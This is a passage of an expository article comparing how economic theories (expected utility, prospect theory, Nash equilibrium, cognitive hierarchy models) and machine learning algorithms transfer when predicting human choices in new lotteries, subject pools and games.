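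$$e_{T,d} = \frac{1}{|S_d|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S_d} \ell\big(f_T(x),\, y\big)$$

Here $S_d$ is the data from the new domain, $x$ describes a choice problem, $y$ is what a person did, and $\ell$ is the loss, for example the squared difference between forecast and outcome.

One such number is not very informative, because it depends on which two domains the researcher happened to have. Andrews and colleagues therefore ask how large the error is likely to be when the domains are drawn at random. Suppose four laboratories have each asked their own participants what some lotteries are worth to them. A researcher fits a model on the data from one laboratory, tests it on each of the others, and records the typical error in dollars.

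| | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C | Tested on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fitted on A** | – | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| **Fitted on B** | 3 | – | 5 | 8 |
| **Fitted on C** | 4 | 4 | – | 10 |
| **Fitted on D** | 6 | 5 | 7 | – |

A model fitted at one of these four laboratories could also be used to predict the behavior of participants at a fifth. If nothing sets the fifth laboratory apart in advance, the error will be at most $10, the largest in the table above, with a probability of at least 60%. In a table covering all five laboratories, the largest error would involve two of them, one for fitting and one for testing. The chance that the fifth laboratory is one of those two is 2 in 5. In the other 3 cases out of 5, the largest error is already in the table above, so no error at the fifth laboratory can exceed it.

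The general method works the same way. With $n$ domains, of which the researcher uses $r$ for fitting, Andrews and colleagues compute the error for every possible choice of training and test domains. They then cut off the same small share, $1-\tau$, at each end of the resulting list. What remains is a forecast interval, which contains the error on a new domain with a probability of at least

$$(2\tau - 1)\,\frac{n-r}{n+1}$$

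With 44 domains, one of them used for fitting, and $\tau = 0.95$, the guarantee is 86%. Adding domains strengthens the guarantee but doesn't shrink the interval to a point, because some pairs of domains are less alike than others.

The guarantee requires that the domains be exchangeable, meaning that nobody could have predicted how the new one would differ from the rest. The guarantee could fail if researchers picked the earlier sites because they expected large effects there. Andrews and colleagues also derive weaker guarantees that apply when the analyst can put a limit on how unusual the new domain is.

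### Flexible algorithms within and across subject pools

They applied the method to certainty equivalents, where a person's certainty equivalent for a lottery is the sure amount she considers just as good as the lottery. The data came from 14 papers and 44 subject pools, 30 of which belonged to a single study run in 30 countries. Each pool contained between 72 and 8,906 reported values.

The first of the two theories was expected utility with one parameter for risk aversion. The second was cumulative prospect theory, in which people also misjudge probabilities. For a lottery that pays $z_1$ with probability $p$ and $z_2$ otherwise, with neither prize negative, its value is

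$$w(p)\,z_1^{\alpha} + (1-w(p))\,z_2^{\alpha}, \qquad w(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

With $\delta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, for example, a person treats a 10% chance as 25%. If $\alpha = 1$, a 10% chance of $100 is worth $25 to them instead of $10. A fourth parameter replaces $\alpha$ for losses.

The two algorithms, a random forest and kernel regression, were general-purpose and received only the two prizes and the probability. A random forest averages the forecasts of many decision trees. Kernel regression bases its forecast on the training lotteries that most resemble the new one.

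The table compares the models' errors. The first column gives the error on held-out data from the same pool the model was fitted on. The other two give 86% forecast intervals for the error when a model is fitted on one pool and tested on another. The second column is in dollars, and the third is relative to the error of the best model fitted on the test pool itself.

| | Error within a pool (random forest = 1) | Transfer error | Transfer error relative to the best fitted model |
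|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | $2.56–16.41 | 1.04–2.14 |
| Prospect theory, four parameters | 1.06 | $2.46–15.99 | 1.02–2.62 |
| Random forest | 1 | $2.71–31.39 | 1.02–6.42 |
| Kernel regression | about 1 | $2.75–33.62 | 1.02–5.33 |

Within a pool, each algorithm predicted better than both theories in 38 of the 44 cases, but by a small margin. Across pools, the lower ends of the error intervals are nearly the same for all four methods, but the upper ends, in dollars, are about twice as high for the algorithms as for the theories. Expected utility, which has one parameter, had the largest held-out error within a pool, but it had the lowest upper limit across pools when error was measured relative to the best fitted model.

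The random forest predicted better than four-parameter prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs of pools, but rarely by much. Where it predicted worse, its error was up to 32.8 times as large as prospect theory's. The risk of such large errors matters a lot to someone who can't check the forecasts against new data before using them, but may not matter much to someone who can.

The result also held when Andrews and colleagues let the new pool differ systematically from the old ones. However large a difference they allowed, the worst-case upper limit for prospect theory stayed below the one for the random forest. They also repeated the analysis with each paper as a single domain, because 30 pools from one study are hardly independent, and the algorithms again transferred worse. The conclusion is a little more cautious in a later version of the paper, a chapter of co-author Wu's (2026) dissertation,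 *Computational Methods in Economics*, where the abstract calls the finding "suggestive evidence".

### New people or new lotteries

Learned quirks of particular groups of people do not seem to explain why the algorithms transferred poorly in other tests. If the participants in one pool liked prizes that contain a lucky number, a random forest could learn this and wrongly predict it in other pools, while prospect theory has no parameter for it. Andrews and colleagues tested this explanation with the 30-country study, in which 29 of the pools valued the same 28 lotteries and the last one valued 24 of them. They fitted the models in one country and tested them in another, where learned quirks should have made the algorithms less accurate, but the intervals for transfer error were indistinguishable.

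They then treated each of the 24 shared lotteries in the same data as its own domain, pooling the answers from all countries. Now only the lottery changed between fitting and testing, and the theories did far better than the algorithms, by an even larger margin than in the main analysis.

An example adapted from the paper shows why. Suppose a decision tree and an expected utility model are both trained on one lottery, a 50% chance of $10, which people value at $3. The tree fits this perfectly by predicting $3 for every lottery, and expected utility does so with an exponent of about 0.58 on money. If people in another country value the same lottery at $4, both models are off by $1. But suppose people value a new lottery, which pays $20 with probability 10% and $10 otherwise, at $11. Expected utility predicts almost $11, while the tree still predicts $3, even though the lottery always pays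 at least $10.

This comparison puts the algorithms at a disadvantage. Nobody would normally train a random forest on a single lottery, from which it can only learn to repeat the average answer. The theories still predicted better when Andrews and colleagues trained on three or five lotteries, but those are also very small training sets. The two algorithms also extrapolate poorly by design. A random forest never predicts above the highest value it was trained on, and this form of kernel regression predicts close to zero for a lottery unlike any in its training data. A flexible model that kept its forecast between the two prizes would avoid the worst of these errors.

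Games show some sign of the same pattern. In Fudenberg and Liang's experiments, the level-1 model's accuracy changed far less when new people played the same laboratory games than when the games changed, although one set of games was chosen to be difficult for a closely related model.

### Theories of play with borrowed parameters

In *Comparing theories of one-shot play out of treatment*, Külpmann and Kuzmics (2022) tested theories of play on new games without refitting the theories. They calibrated each theory on existing data from other games and people, then collected new data on games with two and three actions.

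The clearest details are in slides that Külpmann and Kuzmics presented in July 2020, when the study had only two-action games. They took the parameters from Wright and Leyton-Brown's pooled data, in which about three-quarters of the games had three actions per player, so both the size of the games and the players changed. They also tested a version of each theory with risk aversion and took its strength from lottery experiments, so that parameter had to carry over to another kind of task. The 147 participants, at the University of Warwick, each played 20 games once, without feedback.

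Ten of the games were versions of hawk–dove, in which each player does best by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses. The rest were versions of matching pennies:

| | Column plays U | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays U** | $z$, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row plays D** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The payoff $z$ ranged from 1 to 10, and everyone played both positions. For each game, the slides list each theory's forecast and the share of people who chose U. The typical gap between the two (the root mean square, in percentage points) was as follows.

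| | Hawk–dove | Matching pennies, row | Matching pennies, column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 17 | 24 | 18 |
| Nash equilibrium | 21 | 24 | 10 |
| Nash equilibrium with risk aversion | 9 | 24 | 6 |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 11 | 12 | 15 |
| Poisson cognitive hierarchy | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| Poisson-QCH | 13 | 19 | 18 |
| Poisson-QCH with risk aversion | 9 | 8 | 12 |

With 147 people per game, even a perfect forecast would miss by about 4 points.

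With the parameters that Wright and Leyton-Brown had fitted, their recommended model, Poisson-QCH, did worse than quantal response equilibrium in all three groups and predicted the column player's choices hardly better than random guessing. Nash equilibrium, which had predicted badly on the pooled data, was among the best theories in two of the groups once it included risk aversion. These games suit Nash equilibrium better than most games do, because in them it never gives zero probability to an action that people choose.

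In equilibrium, the row player has to choose U half the time whatever $z$ is, because only then is the column player indifferent between the two actions. A change in row's own payoff should therefore affect only column's behavior. But the share of row players who chose U rose from 63% when $z$ was 1 to 84% when it was 10. Column players were much closer to the theory's prediction. When $z$ was 10, 27% of them chose U, exactly the forecast of Nash equilibrium with risk aversion.

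Poisson-QCH's poor forecasts may be due more to a mismatch in units than to the theory. Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated a precision of 0.20 per US cent. The forecasts in the slides appear to use a precision of about 0.2 per unit of payoff, in games that paid out in pounds. If a payoff of 10 meant ten pounds, the original estimate would have implied almost no noise. The mismatch may also explain part of the benefit from adding risk aversion. Risk aversion alone makes 10 less attractive compared with 1, so it should pull the forecast for the row player towards 50%. But when $z$ was 10, adding it moved the Poisson-QCH forecast from 63% to 73%, closer to the true 84%, so the risk-averse version must also have been less noisy in effect.

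The published study reached similar conclusions with a larger set of games. Most theories had some predictive power in most groups, but none was best in every group. Nash equilibrium with risk aversion was among the best in four of the six groups. The other two groups were positions like the row player's above, in games resembling matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors. The study compares theories only with one another, so we can't tell from it whether a neural network trained on the same earlier data would have done better or worse.

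### Repeated games with new payoffs

People learn when they play repeatedly, so a model has to predict how experience in one game affects play in the next. *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* (Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, 2024) studies the prisoner's dilemma when each round is followed by another with a fixed probability $\delta$. Economists call each sequence of rounds a supergame. Participants play many supergames in a session, and the payoffs and $\delta$ vary between experiments.

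Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder use a simple model in which a player's choice in the first round of a supergame depends on the game's parameters and on what she has learned from earlier supergames. Her later choices depend only on what happened in the previous round. They simulate whole sessions of such players and compare the simulated cooperation rates with the real ones. On data not used for fitting, the model predicted cooperation at least as well as machine learning algorithms and models with more parameters. Because it simulates learning, it can also forecast how cooperation would change if a session lasted longer.

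A forecast for new payoffs needs some way to compare one prisoner's dilemma with another. In their online appendix, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder sort sessions by two thresholds for $\delta$. We can work these out for the prisoner's dilemma in the first section, where mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. Consider a player who cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. Two such players are in equilibrium if the gain from defecting once is no more than the later loss:

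$$5 - 3 \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,(3-1), \qquad \text{so } \delta \ge 0.5$$

The second threshold is stricter. It asks whether this strategy also does at least as well as always defecting when the other player is equally likely to use either one. That requires

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{3}{1-\delta} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2}\left(5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{so } \delta \ge 0.6$$

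With $\delta = 0.55$, cooperation is an equilibrium but a risky one. With $\delta = 0.8$, $\delta$ exceeds the second threshold by 0.2. A model can use this margin to extrapolate, because it can be computed for payoffs that nobody has played yet. A decision tree given the four payoffs and $\delta$ separately would have to learn how they are related from the sessions in its training data.

Unlike in the lotteries, the simple model here extends to new payoffs without giving up accuracy on familiar data. Liang lists average cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma among the problems where economic models predict nearly as well as flexible algorithms can. But only the payoffs vary here, and predicting play under new payoffs in the same game is much easier than predicting play in a game with a different structure.

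### Theory inside a flexible model

Researchers can combine a theory with an algorithm. Andrews and colleagues point out that their method would work equally well for such hybrids, but they did not test any.

*Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky et al., 2025) tests BEAST-GB, a model that predicts how people choose between lotteries. BEAST is a behavioural theory in which people combine an estimate of each option's average payoff with a few imagined outcomes. Gradient-boosted decision trees learn from data how to use and correct the theory's predictions. BEAST-GB won an open competition for predicting such choices, and predicted better than neural networks trained on large datasets. It also predicted choices in experiments that were not in its training data, and was more accurate than using the choices observed in other experiments as the prediction.

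This is good evidence that a flexible model can extrapolate if one of its inputs already does. If the tree that predicts $3 for everything also received the theory's forecast of nearly $11, it would only have to learn to use that forecast. But this evidence again comes from individual choices, where nobody has to predict what another person will do. The comparable models for games are the network that sets the precision in a level-k model and the combination of ElementaryNet with Poisson-QCH. These were tested on new games from the same generator or from the same twelve studies, so the results don't show whether the theory in the models helps with other kinds of game.

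### Better structure or too little variety

The theories carried over better to new lotteries, perhaps because they contain a relationship that holds across choice problems, which a general-purpose algorithm has to learn from data. Or the algorithms may have been trained on too narrow a range of problems.

If theories transfer better because of their structure, they should still predict better than models without a theory on problems outside the training range, even when that range is wide, and a theory with the wrong structure should transfer badly. If the models without a theory did worse because their training data had too little variety, the gap should close as the data becomes more diverse, even if no theory is added.

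The lottery data give considerable support to the second explanation. Andrews and colleagues tried to predict how much worse the random forest would do than prospect theory in each pair of pools, using only facts about the lotteries. Facts about the training lotteries alone reduced the squared error of these predictions by about 60%, while facts about the test lotteries alone barely helped. The best single predictor was whether the larger prize varied in the training pool. When the training data came from one of the three pools where it did not vary, the random forest's error was on average 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times otherwise. Training on three pools instead of one also narrowed the gap between the two models.

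The gap did not disappear, though, and three pools are too few to show what size it would settle at. Prospect theory with four parameters is flexible enough to fit most patterns of certainty equivalents, so lower flexibility can't fully explain the difference. The matching-pennies result also supports the structural explanation, this time through a theory's failure. Nash equilibrium includes a precise but incorrect rule about how a player responds to her own payoffs, and the theory missed by 24 points wherever the forecast depended on that rule.

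A varied sample is harder to collect for games than for lotteries because games take more numbers to describe. A lottery with two prizes takes three numbers, a two-by-two game takes eight and a three-by-three game takes 18. Zhu and colleagues needed 2,416 games to cover part of the two-by-two case, and within that range their plain network beat every theory. Covering larger games as densely would take far more data. GameNet and ElementaryNet reduce the problem because they treat games that differ only in the order of their actions as the same game, which neither of the lottery algorithms could do. They may well transfer better than a random forest, but the published tests split games at random, so we can't tell from them.

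A more direct test would be to train ElementaryNet and Poisson-QCH on each of the twelve studies used for ElementaryNet, one at a time, and score them on the other eleven. By the formula above, the range of each model's 132 errors would contain its error on a thirteenth study with a probability of at least 85%, if the studies are exchangeable. But a single study has only about 30 games on average, so ElementaryNet would probably do badly just because its training data lacked variety. Training on six studies at a time would be fairer to it and would show whether its disadvantage shrinks, but the guaranteed probability would fall to 46% because fewer studies would be left for testing.
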